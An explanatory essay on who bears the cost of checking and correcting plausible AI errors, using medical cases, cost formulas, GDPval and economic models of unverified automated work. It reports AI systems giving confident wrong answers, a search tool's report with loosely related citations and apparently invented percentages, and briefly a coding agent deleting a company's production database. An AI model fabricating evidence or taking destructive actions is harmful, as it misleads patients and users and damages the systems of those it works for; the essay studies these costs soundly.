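# Who pays to correct plausible AI errors, and how that cost escapes evaluation

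## What a plausible AI error is and what it takes to correct one

A plausible error is a wrong AI output whose wording, form or reasoning gives the reader no obvious sign that it is wrong. The better-known term is hallucination, which *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, defines as information that appears plausible but is incorrect, unsupported by the evidence or fabricated. But a plausible error need not involve invention, since a chatbot can start from true facts and still reach a sensible-looking but false conclusion.

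The correction cost of a plausible AI error is the time and money that people spend checking for it, fixing it, persuading those who believed it that it is wrong, and dealing with the consequences of missing it. Some of that cost falls on people who neither asked the question nor built the system, and researchers disagree about how large it is and whether evaluations of AI already count it.

### A blood test in London

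The Star's *People are uploading their medical records to AI chatbots* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the case of Mollie Kerr, a 26-year-old New Yorker living in London. When she saw in her patient portal that her blood work showed hormone imbalances, she felt too frightened to wait for her doctor and pasted the full report into ChatGPT. The reply listed several possible conditions but described the "most likely" as a tumour of the pituitary, the gland that regulates much of the hormone system, or a rare condition linked to such tumours. Her doctor agreed to order an MRI, which showed no tumour. An endocrinologist then could not help, and her primary care doctor has not found the cause. Kerr has since gone back to ChatGPT for new suggestions, some of which she found useful.

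Checking took the doctor's time and the scan. Repair means replacing the wrong answer with a right one, which nobody has done here, since doctors could rule out the tumour but not explain the hormones. Persuading Kerr took almost no effort, because she accepted the scan. Her doctor looked into the suggestion promptly, so there were no consequences of a missed error to handle, apart from any worry she felt while she waited.

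The chatbot's guess of a pituitary tumour was plausible, so the doctor could not dismiss it without a scan. That plausibility also makes it hard to say how much of the scan's cost to attribute to the AI, since a cautious doctor might have ordered one anyway.

### An error that persuasion did not reach

A second case went much worse. Joe Riley, a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, an often slow-moving blood cancer. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026) recounts that his oncologist told him in August 2024 that it was time to start treatment. Riley came to their next appointment convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the cancer turns aggressive, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. The oncologist found no sign of Richter's in his laboratory results or scans. Riley's evidence was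 a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine that cites its sources.

His son Ben discovered the report in the patient portal and emailed two experts whose research it cited. One of them, David Bond, found that the cited studies were only loosely related to the question and that some percentages looked made up. He could not recognise the summary of his own work. Both experts replied within hours and backed the oncologist, so checking and correcting the report took less than a day.

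In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Ben Riley writes that he passed the experts' answers on to his father, who did not respond. Joe Riley agreed to treatment only months later, as his health failed, and by then he was so frail that he needed a break after a few infusions. He died in December 2025, with the leukaemia among the official causes. Ben Riley does not think AI killed his father. He considers it possible, "perhaps even likely", that his father, who had deep misgivings about hospitals, would have found some other research to justify refusing treatment.

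### Why plausibility raises the price

A reader can see at a glance that a patient's age of 400 is wrong, but catching a plausible error requires checking the evidence, which takes more and more work as the checks go deeper. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this in an economic model of workers who hand tasks to an AI system. One form it uses for the chance of catching an error is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort spent checking and α is the checker's skill. This chance rises quickly at first and then levels off as effort increases. The cost of checking rises faster with each step, because early checks catch glaring mistakes while deeper ones require redoing the calculation, consulting outside sources or asking a specialist. The model treats α as a trait of the worker, but a more convincing error would have the same effect as a less skilled checker.

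The reader also does not know in advance which answers are wrong, and so has to check the right ones too. In *The Checking Problem*, a 2026 paper on AI in regulated firms, reviewers using a plain tool that gave no signal of its own confidence had no basis for checking less than 100% of its output. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to check to 49%.

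A plausible error also takes more work to repair because the reader has to find it first, whereas an obvious error usually shows where it is. Ma (2026) writes in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that to test a scientific paper's reasoning, a reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and check that the evidence supports the claims. A careful author would have had this reasoning in mind. AI-written text may never have had any behind it, so the person repairing it may find no original reasoning to restore. Bond, for example, could not have corrected the percentages because they had no source.

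People are harder to persuade that an answer is wrong when it looks good and they have reason to trust it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded a language model's answers to 150 patient questions from an online health platform, and 44% were rated low accuracy. Lay participants then rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them. They found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as real doctors' answers, and reported a strong inclination to follow them. The model was an early one. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people saw fifteen short chatbot exchanges, five of them wrong. Participants generally trusted the accurate answers more, but the share who rejected a wrong answer ranged from 76.5% for advice on heartburn to 41.7% for advice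 on chest pain and on a headache with disturbed vision. Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were wrong without a clinician's review, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the range is wide enough to suggest that some errors are much harder than others for a lay reader to spot.

Citations can make it even harder to persuade someone that an AI is wrong. Joe Riley knew not to trust AI blindly and often read the papers behind its answers, so when his son objected he could send one back as proof. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a milder form of this problem in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI*. He sometimes spends the first ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of what a chatbot recommended. He still calls the trend "generally healthy", and whether such patients take up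 more of clinicians' time on average is a question for the patient studies.

When nobody notices an error, the harm it does depends on how long it goes uncorrected and what people do because of it. Obvious errors seldom last. Riley's lasted through most of a year, and his oncologist had noted in the file that the window for treatment might close during that year.

### Who does the work

The user often does at least some of the checking, and a colleague who receives the output may have to do some too. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked staff at Microsoft what counts as good and bad practice when a co-worker's AI-supported work reaches them. In 187 of the answers (18.9%), respondents complained that the sender had saved effort by passing it on to the recipient, who then had to verify claims, cut through needless length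 or redo the task. Office workers call the worst of this material "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful.

Sometimes the work falls to an expert outside the exchange, as it did to Bond in Ohio. Peer reviewers are routinely in this position. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that the checks authors skip pass to reviewers, who cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis in a manuscript.

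Institutions pay when they employ the checkers, order the scans or compensate the people harmed. They can also stop paying without appearing to. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how, when submissions exceed the capacity to review them, approvals continue at the old rate but review becomes nominal, and third parties bear the consequences of the errors that get through. The burden can also fall on the public. Ma points out that every reader who needs to rely on a scientific paper has to verify it afresh, so one careless author can cause many people to repeat the same work.

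Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone other than those who decide to carry out the activity. Bond's time is a clear example, since he neither consulted Perplexity nor built it. A hospital that buys an AI tool and pays its own staff to check the output bears an internal cost, however large, because the same organisation makes the decision and pays for it. Many cases lie in between. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, a failed task costs the institution twice what it costs the worker who chose how carefully to check. That gap is enough to make even a worker who is neither lazy nor biased check less than the employer would want. Their equations cover only the worker and the employer, so they leave out any patient or customer who suffers from the failure, as well as the work of persuading anyone.

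### What a score leaves open, and what to compare it with

The usual measure of an AI system is benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test questions it answers correctly. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave three chatbots 500 multiple-choice questions of the kind Kerr's blood test might raise. ChatGPT-5.2 answered 480 correctly, or 96%. Expert raters found a clearly unsafe or guideline-breaking recommendation in 2% to 5% of the chatbots' free-text answers to the same cases, depending on the chatbot.

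The multiple-choice test required exactly one option for every question, so a system could not abstain by declining to answer or admitting that it didn't know. Suppose a second system got the same 480 right and left the other 20 blank. Its accuracy would also be 96%, but its users would get 20 visible gaps instead of 20 confident mistakes. Somebody would still have to find those 20 answers elsewhere. A high score also doesn't mean that people can tell good answers from bad. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that a reader who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, while catching none of its errors.

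The gross cost of correction is the total time spent on it. The net cost subtracts the time AI saved and the time that correcting human work would have taken anyway. Say a manager saves an hour by using AI to draft a report, and a colleague then spends 40 minutes fixing the draft. The gross cost is 40 minutes. If the manager's own draft would have needed 15 minutes of fixing, the net cost is 40 − 60 − 15, or minus 35 minutes, so the office saves time overall. But the colleague still spends 25 minutes more than they would have without AI, which is an external cost. Much of the argument over AI errors comes from people looking at only the net cost or only the external cost.

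Time alone can also mislead. In the illustration that Huang and colleagues use, the worker gets 75% of tasks right unaided and the AI gets 65%. Let a task done by hand cost five units of effort and a check of the AI's answer one, and let the worker redo by hand every task where the check finds an error. Over 100 tasks the model then gives:

| | Worker's effort | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|
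| No AI | 500 | 25 |
| AI, worker catches two errors in three | 217 | about 18 |
| AI, worker catches one error in three | 158 | about 26 |

The worker who misses more errors redoes less work and so spends the fewest hours, but leaves more wrong results than there would be without AI. An office that tracked only hours would prefer this outcome, shown in the bottom row.

Any such comparison should include the top row, because people make mistakes too. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to real questions about drug treatment. The physicians did better overall, but both made clinically relevant errors. A doctor's judgment can also need correcting. Elliot Royce, another patient in the article about Kerr, had a heart condition that his doctor thought it enough to monitor. On ChatGPT's advice, he pushed for a more invasive test, which revealed an 85%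 blockage in an artery, and he received a stent. Laura Adams, an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that a chatbot should be compared with reality, not perfection, and for someone uninsured or facing a long wait, the reality may be no care at all. Ben Riley made the same comparison when he asked what his father would have done in a world without AI.

No one can run that comparison for a single patient, and studies of many patients leave several questions in dispute. Does telling people that an answer was wrong undo its effect on them, or was Joe Riley's refusal to change his mind typical? Do doctors and other experts still lose time overall, after counting the time they save when AI has made patients and colleagues better prepared? As models make fewer errors, do the remaining ones become harder to spot? Can anyone measure the time and effort correction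 takes well enough to report it alongside an accuracy score?

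## The view that accuracy scores omit a cost other people pay

An accuracy score counts every wrong answer the same, whether it is a garbled sentence that a reader would dismiss in a second or a treatment plan with citations that takes a specialist an afternoon to correct. The score also doesn't record who would have to correct the errors. Critics who start from this point still think accuracy is worth measuring, but they object that companies choose AI systems using a number that leaves out the work of dealing with wrong answers, and that much of this work falls on people who had no part in the choice.

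### Errors of very different sizes

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) examine the size of errors. They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the task from a 2016 competition for statisticians, which was to write a single script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, working from written instructions without seeing the data. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effect in every dataset and could measure how far off each estimate was instead of just marking it right or wrong.

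Codex wrote 20 scripts from the same instructions. Three failed to run. Eight used an existing software package for the difficult statistics and did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries. Five went badly wrong, with typical errors ranging from about 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations of the outcome. For comparison, statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. A pass-or-fail benchmark would give these five scripts the same mark as the three that failed to run.

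The experiment shows how much a pass-or-fail mark can leave out, but its largest errors, such as a treatment effect of 200 billion standard deviations, are also the easiest to notice. The script that was off by about 3 standard deviations is more worrying, because a hurried reader might take its results for a surprising finding. The absurd results are harder to fix than to notice. Perrett and colleagues traced them to subtle conceptual mistakes, such as reweighting the sample incorrectly, that take a trained statistician to find, but did not measure how long that takes.

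They tested one model, since superseded, on one task with one prompt. For their broader claim, that good benchmark results do not carry over to real workplaces, they rely partly on other people's findings, some of which fit it only loosely. For example, they cite a report that 95% of company pilots of language models brought no return on investment, but a pilot can fail to bring a return for reasons unrelated to errors. They also cite leading models' score of only 10% on a hard academic exam, which is itself an accuracy score. Their other example, a coding agent that deleted a company's production database, shows that such errors happen but not how often.

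### The expected cost of an answer

The size of an error is only one part of what it costs. A fuller account also needs the time people spend checking and how often they miss something. The expected cost of one AI answer is then:

C = c + e[d·r + (1 − d)·h]

Here c is the time someone spends checking the answer, e is the error rate, d is the share of errors the check catches, r is the time it takes to repair a caught error, and h is the later loss from a missed one. The checker spends c on every answer, right or wrong. If someone already believes an error, the effort of persuading them otherwise counts towards r if the check caught the error and towards h if it did not. Accuracy is 1 − e, so it leaves out c, d, r and h.

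Two invented models show how much those quantities can matter. Model A is 90% accurate and makes obvious errors. Checking one of its answers takes two minutes and catches every error, and each repair takes ten minutes. Model B is 95% accurate and makes plausible errors. Checking takes five minutes and catches four errors in five, a repair takes 20 minutes, and a missed error costs someone 120 minutes later on. For 100 answers, the costs in minutes are:

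| | Model A | Model B | Who may pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking (c) | 200 | 500 | The user, or whoever receives the answer unchecked |
| Repairing caught errors (r) | 100 | 80 | The user, a colleague or an outside expert |
| Missed errors (h) | 0 | 120 | Usually a third party, such as a patient, customer or later reader |
| Total | 300 | 700 | |

Model B makes half as many errors as Model A but takes up more than twice as much of people's time. Checking B's answers adds 300 minutes and missed errors add 120, while repairs take 20 minutes less, for a net increase of 400 minutes. B would take no more time than A only if people could check each of its answers in one minute, half the time they need to check one of A's, whose errors are obvious. Even if B made no errors, people would still spend 500 minutes checking its answers at their current pace.

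If they stopped checking, all five of B's errors would get through and cause 600 minutes of later trouble. That is less than the 700 minutes B takes with checking, but still twice A's total. With these numbers, checking B is a poor use of time, because it takes 580 minutes of checks and repairs to prevent 480 minutes of trouble.

That changes if each missed error takes up a full working day, or 480 minutes. Using B then takes 1,060 minutes in total with checking and 2,400 without, so checking is clearly worthwhile overall. But the user who decides whether to check may not be the person who loses the day. Checking and repairing still take that user 580 minutes, while skipping the check takes none of their time unless some of the later harm falls on them. They save time by checking only if they bear at least 145 of the 480 minutes lost to each missed error, or about 30%. If they bear less,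 skipping the check saves them time but adds 1,340 minutes to the total.

This is the simplest form of the external-cost argument, and it applies even when the user knows exactly how often B is wrong. Missed errors are the most likely to fall on a third party, but checking and repair do too whenever a user forwards an answer without reading it properly. David Bond, for example, took on c when he reviewed Joe Riley's Perplexity report, which he had not asked for.

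The example shows that the ranking of two models can flip, but not how often this happens. Different invented numbers would favour B. For instance, if a missed error wastes 120 minutes, an unchecked model that is more than 97.5% accurate beats A. The formula also treats c and d as separate, although more time spent checking usually catches more errors. It leaves out the correct answers that a wary checker rejects, and it doesn't subtract the time AI saved.

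Even a careful check of a long document may catch few errors. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model a reviewer who can check only a small fraction of an AI-written document's claims before deciding whether to publish it. In their model, a clean check is weaker evidence the longer the document is, and especially weak when errors are rare. For example, suppose a reviewer checks five claims at random from a report of 50. If five of the 50 claims are false, the reviewer has a 42% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. The second report is more accurate, but the reviewer would have to check half its claims to have an even chance of finding the error.

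### Brandolini's law

People complained about how much work it takes to refute nonsense well before chatbots existed. In January 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had just read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watched former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attack each other on a talk show. The remark became especially popular after someone shared a picture of a conference talk Brandolini gave in May 2014, according to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Phil Williamson, an environmental researcher at the University of East Anglia, cited Brandolini's remark in the journal *Nature* while urging his colleagues to correct falsehoods online anyway, according to Climate Home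 News' *Climate scientists urged to fight back against ‘bullshit’*.

Some cases fit Brandolini's law very well. Jeff Yates, a disinformation journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes. He had to go through every claim, call experts, transcribe the interviews and write something people would want to read. But the law is sometimes wrong. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* describes it as a general observation, not an established fact.

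For the benchmark *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted seven leading models to write 5,880 false or misleading news articles, then had AI agents with web search check facts in them. Checking the articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them. Because the researchers sought falsehoods, we can learn little from the articles about the mistakes ordinary users encounter, but the difference in cost is still informative.

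Even so, a high ratio doesn't by itself mean that correcting errors takes a lot of work. If the price of generating text halves, the ratio doubles, although nobody has to spend a minute longer on checking. But cheap generation does increase the amount of text that needs to be checked. Ma argues that writing a plausible scientific paper used to take enough expertise and time to keep many bad ones from being written, and that AI has weakened this filter without making papers much easier to verify. Peer review copes only as long as the effort of checking a paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what reviewers can manage. Ma calls the result of exceeding that limit "epistemic pollution", meaning a scientific literature that fills up with work that looks sound but that nobody can rely on.

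Ma doubts that better AI will be enough to solve this, even though it should make fewer errors and catch more of them. Paper mills, which produce papers for sale, and authors in a hurry can keep using less reliable systems as long as journals and employers reward plausible work. This seems right however good the best models become. Ma also argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better verifier still has to work through each one. This is less convincing, because many copies of an AI verifier can work at the same time. The argument depends on automated checking remaining poor, as Ma reports it was in recent tests on finding significant errors in manuscripts.

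Some kinds of work reverse Brandolini's law. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a program can check a proposed complement to a DNA sequence one position at a time, and how a conservation law can sometimes rule out a wrong answer in physics with little effort. When asked to find a stretch of DNA that could code for a protein, models almost never produced a valid answer, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. Where such checks exist and rule out the errors that matter, c is low and the checks soon expose plausible errors.

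### Why a firm might release work it has not checked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the external-cost argument to the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They begin with the cost of automating a task, i:

c_A(i) = H_i / [K_C × (A + K_IP)]

H_i stands for the complexity of the task, K_C for computing power, A for public knowledge and K_IP for a firm's private knowledge, such as its records of unusual cases. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of having a person verify the result is:

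c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is the expert's wage, S_nm is the expert's accumulated experience, and t_fb is the time before anyone learns whether the result was right. That time can range from milliseconds for an error a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. Computing power does not appear in this equation, so better computers lower the cost of automating a task but not the cost of having a person verify it.

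In the model, a firm automates a task when c_A is below w, and can afford to verify it when c_H is below B, the most it is willing to spend on verification. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap, Δm = m_A − m_H, as the share of tasks that meet the first condition minus the share that meet the second. The risk comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because a firm can profit by releasing that work unchecked.

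They then estimate how much harmful work reaches other people:

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

L_a is the amount of work AI does, s_v is the share of it that people can affordably verify, and τ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the AI does what people actually want. Say AI does 1,000 units of work, people can verify 60% of it, and τ is 0.9. X_A is then 40 units. If the amount of work doubles and the verifiable share falls to 50%, X_A rises to 100, even though τ is unchanged. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality. This kind of pollution looks just like the product, unlike factory smoke, which is easy to tell apart from the steel the factory makes. One of their examples is software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw.

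How much a firm spends on checking depends on ℓ, which is what each unit of X_A costs it in lawsuits, insurance premiums or damaged reputation. When ℓ is close to zero, the firm does best by checking as little as it can, like the user who loses nothing when an error is missed. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to make firms carry liability insurance or hold capital in proportion to the harm their AI could do. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic effects of the most advanced systems.

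The paper is theoretical and contains no new data. The authors choose the values for wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power. Their central result, that automation gets cheaper faster than verification, follows almost directly from including computing power in the equation for the cost of automation but not in the one for verification. They also consider having AI do the verifying, which makes checking cheaper too as computing power grows. To keep their conclusion, they assume that an AI checker shares many of the blind spots of the AI it checks, so errors get past both. They represent this with a penalty "much greater than one", but they do not measure it.

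The effect of expertise on c_H, the cost of human verification, also depends on how fast experts' wages rise relative to their experience. In the main model, verification gets cheaper as experts gain experience, and the authors worry that automating junior jobs will leave fewer people who can learn to check AI's work. In an extension, wages rise faster than experience, so verification by more experienced people is more expensive. Training more experts would therefore lower c_H in the main model but raise it in the extension.

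The term c_H also differs from the checking time in the formula for a single answer. It rises the longer the truth takes to come out, because Catalini and colleagues treat the expert as liable for the result in the meantime. By this measure, a five-minute check of a ten-year investment can be prohibitively expensive. This makes sense if the expert has to guarantee the outcome, but it combines the cost of checking with the risk of missing something.

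The paper's real-world observations come from other sources. Early AI products did well in areas such as chat and images, where people can judge the output in seconds. The paper also cites a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Both observations are consistent with the theory, but neither measures what verification costs or how much unchecked work firms release. The paper is most useful for explaining why firms would pass the cost on if verification stays expensive and liability stays weak.

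### What the view needs to be true

The view first requires that c, r and h are high in practice. A low value of one can partly be offset by a high value of another. People who seldom check keep c low but let more errors through, which does little damage only if h is low. Evidence that more accurate models make errors that are harder to spot would strengthen the view, since each remaining error would have a higher c or a lower d. If many important tasks have easy and reliable checks, a plain accuracy score leaves out much less. A scoring rule that penalises wrong answers more than blank ones would capture some of the missing cost, though it wouldn't show who bears it.

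The view also holds only if the people who bear the cost cannot pass it back. A manager who receives a bad report can return it to its author, and a client can refuse to pay for it. If they do so reliably, the author has a reason to check next time, and the cost is no longer external even if it remains large. Passing it back is harder when the harm appears years later, or when complaining would take longer than a ten-minute repair. It is harder still for an outsider such as Bond.

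*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses transaction-cost economics, which studies when firms buy a service and when they do the work themselves, to argue that firms cannot simply outsource the checking of AI output. A physician who notices an invented drug dose relies on specialist knowledge that a general-purpose reviewer lacks. AI errors are also hard to predict, so a firm cannot write a contract that fully specifies an adequate check. This is a good argument that c will stay high in fields such as medicine and law, but it is weaker evidence of an external cost, since a hospital whose own doctors check its AI tool bears that cost itself.

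Users could have a reason to check even if the people harmed by their missed errors recovered only part of the loss from them. In the version of the example where a missed error loses someone a working day, bearing about 30% of that loss is enough to give the user a reason to check. The external-cost argument holds in that case only if the people who lose the day recover less than that share from the person who skipped the check.

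## The view that the cost is already counted, falling, or the user's responsibility

Defenders of current practice have three main replies to the external-cost argument. The first is that serious evaluations already include the time people spend reviewing AI work and redoing what fails. The second is that errors are getting rarer and that customers will drop products that make too many. The third is that, although other people sometimes have to correct the errors, the responsibility lies with whoever passed on the output without checking it.

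### What GDPval counts

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, is the best support for the claim that evaluations already include review. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues explain in *GDPval* (2025) that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on real work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property management. Each task consists of a request, often with files to consult, and an expert's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, the experts estimated that each took them 404 minutes on average.

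Other experts from the same occupation compare unlabelled AI and human versions and pick the better one or call a tie. They judge style and layout as well as correctness, so a version can lose without containing an error. Experts may still recognise a model's style, and Grok's work sometimes mentioned Grok by name. Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of their judgments.

When OpenAI announced the benchmark in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), it wrote that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It also explained that these figures cover only the model's running time and price, and leave out the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a real workplace needs.

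The full paper adds much of that work back. Its simplest calculation has an expert try the model once, review the result and, if it isn't good enough, do the whole task by hand:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time an expert takes to review its work, w is the share of outputs that graders preferred to the human version, and H is the time the task takes by hand. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes and w was 39%. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves the expert 44 minutes per task. That makes the expert 1.12 times faster, not 90 times. An expert who keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough does somewhat better:

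| Model | Win rate | Speedup, model's time only | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Counting only the model's time ranks these four models backwards. GPT-4o was the fastest, but using it would have slowed experts down, because they would have spent 109 minutes reviewing each output and then redone seven out of every eight.

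So the reply is right that at least one prominent evaluation counts both checking and repair. In some ways the calculation underrates the AI. It counts ties as failures, has the expert start again when a small fix might do, and leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a colleague's work anyway. When other experts looked again at a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar".

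In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) shows that GPT-5's speedup would be 3.56 instead of 1.12 if failed outputs took no time to fix. A perfect model running at GPT-5's speed could not exceed 3.56 either, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each output, or 27% of the time the task takes by hand.

### If the reviewer misses something

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. In the formula for a single answer, c is 109 minutes, r is 404 minutes, and d, the share of errors caught, is 100%, so the total excludes h, the later loss from a missed error.

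Suppose instead that the reviewer misses one unsatisfactory output in five. Over 100 tasks, about 12 unsatisfactory outputs reach the people who requested them. Because nobody redoes those 12, the expert's average time falls from 360 minutes to 311, and the speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.30. As in Huang and colleagues' illustration, less careful checking appears to save time, and the client, patient or colleague who relies on the output bears the consequences of any errors.

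For many of the 12, that may be very little, since GDPval counts work as a failure unless it is better than an expert's. But experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is fewer than two in every 100 of all GPT-5's outputs. If one gets past the reviewer and takes up more than about 80 hours of other people's time, it cancels the time saved on all 100 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

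The 109 minutes may also be a poor guide to real reviews, because graders had a human expert's version next to the AI's, and someone who uses AI to avoid doing a task does not. The expert's version must have made some errors easier to notice, although reading two versions also takes longer than reading one.

An experiment with management consultants did measure the errors that got through. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60% got the right answer. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got it right. Lijo divides the 11.5 minutes saved by the increase in wrong answers, 24.5 percentage points, and finds that AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. The figure applies to one unfavourable task and an old model,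 but GDPval offers no equivalent for any model, because nobody audited the work after the review.

GDPval scores have since risen a lot. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The results OpenAI published with the later GPT-6 Astra do not include GDPval.

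These newer scores include ties, which the formula treats as failures. But if an expert accepted every win or tie, and the model and the review took as long as they did for GPT-5, a score of 84.9% would give a speedup of about 2.3. Review would take 109 of the remaining 174 minutes. As models improve, experts redo less work and spend most of their time checking, so any time they save by checking less carefully matters more.

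### How fast errors are falling

The case for optimism about errors is strong. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on its knowledge benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. This rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Astra abstained on about half of those questions, far more often than Sol.

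OpenAI's own tests also show improvement. *Public evidence library*, a website that catalogues claims and their sources, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model in ChatGPT, so the gain reached many people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an internal hallucination score fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra, although this test appears to cover false claims about the model's own abilities, not facts in general. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), writes that the remaining weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

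Models still often get longer tasks wrong. The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Epoch also tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

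Other tests give very different numbers. The top score is 75.5% on the multi-hour banking, law and consulting tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, but 12% on the deliberately difficult benchmark in Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026). Many of the failures may be incomplete work that a recipient would notice at once, so none of the scores shows how often plausible errors occur.

New models also aren't always better at everything. On its own version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 45-point gap means Astra would win about 44% of the time against Sol. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45.

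How much a more accurate AI reduces errors in finished work depends on how people change their checking. In a model by Lijo, a worker needs five minutes of checking on average to find an error if there is one. Repairing an error takes ten minutes if the worker finds it and 600 minutes if not. If all of this time is the worker's own, checking is worthwhile as long as the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that level, a worker who knows the error rate responds to a better AI by checking for less time, and errors keep getting through at the same rate of 0.85 per 100 tasks. A better AI therefore makes the work faster, but it makes the finished work more accurate only once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%.

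The result changes if someone else bears most of the loss. Lijo's formula for the threshold is the time it takes to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost if it is missed and the time it takes to repair. A worker who bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to a missed error stops checking once the error rate falls below 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, this worker passes on five errors per 100 tasks, about six times as many as a worker who bears the full loss. If the AI's error rate then falls to 2%, the worker passes on only two. Better models thus help third parties most when nobody is checking the work, which is an important point in favour of the optimists.

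The exact numbers depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly checking finds errors. In a test of the model with AI reviewers instead of people, nearly every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and those that checked everything found every error.

### When customers can punish errors

The market argument is that AI companies have to keep reducing errors or lose business. This is plausible when the errors hurt the buyer. A software company that pays for a coding assistant also pays the engineers who fix the assistant's bugs. It can try a rival tool on the same work and compare the hours its engineers spend on repairs. If the rival makes fewer mistakes, the company has good reason to switch, even if the better tool costs more.

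The buyer also has to notice the errors and know which product caused them. A bug that crashes a program the same day is easy to trace, but bad tax advice may go unnoticed until an audit years later. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products and services whose quality is hard to judge even after use, such as many car repairs and medical treatments. Plausible errors make AI answers more like credence goods, so customers may choose products for their speed, price or tone, which are easier to judge.

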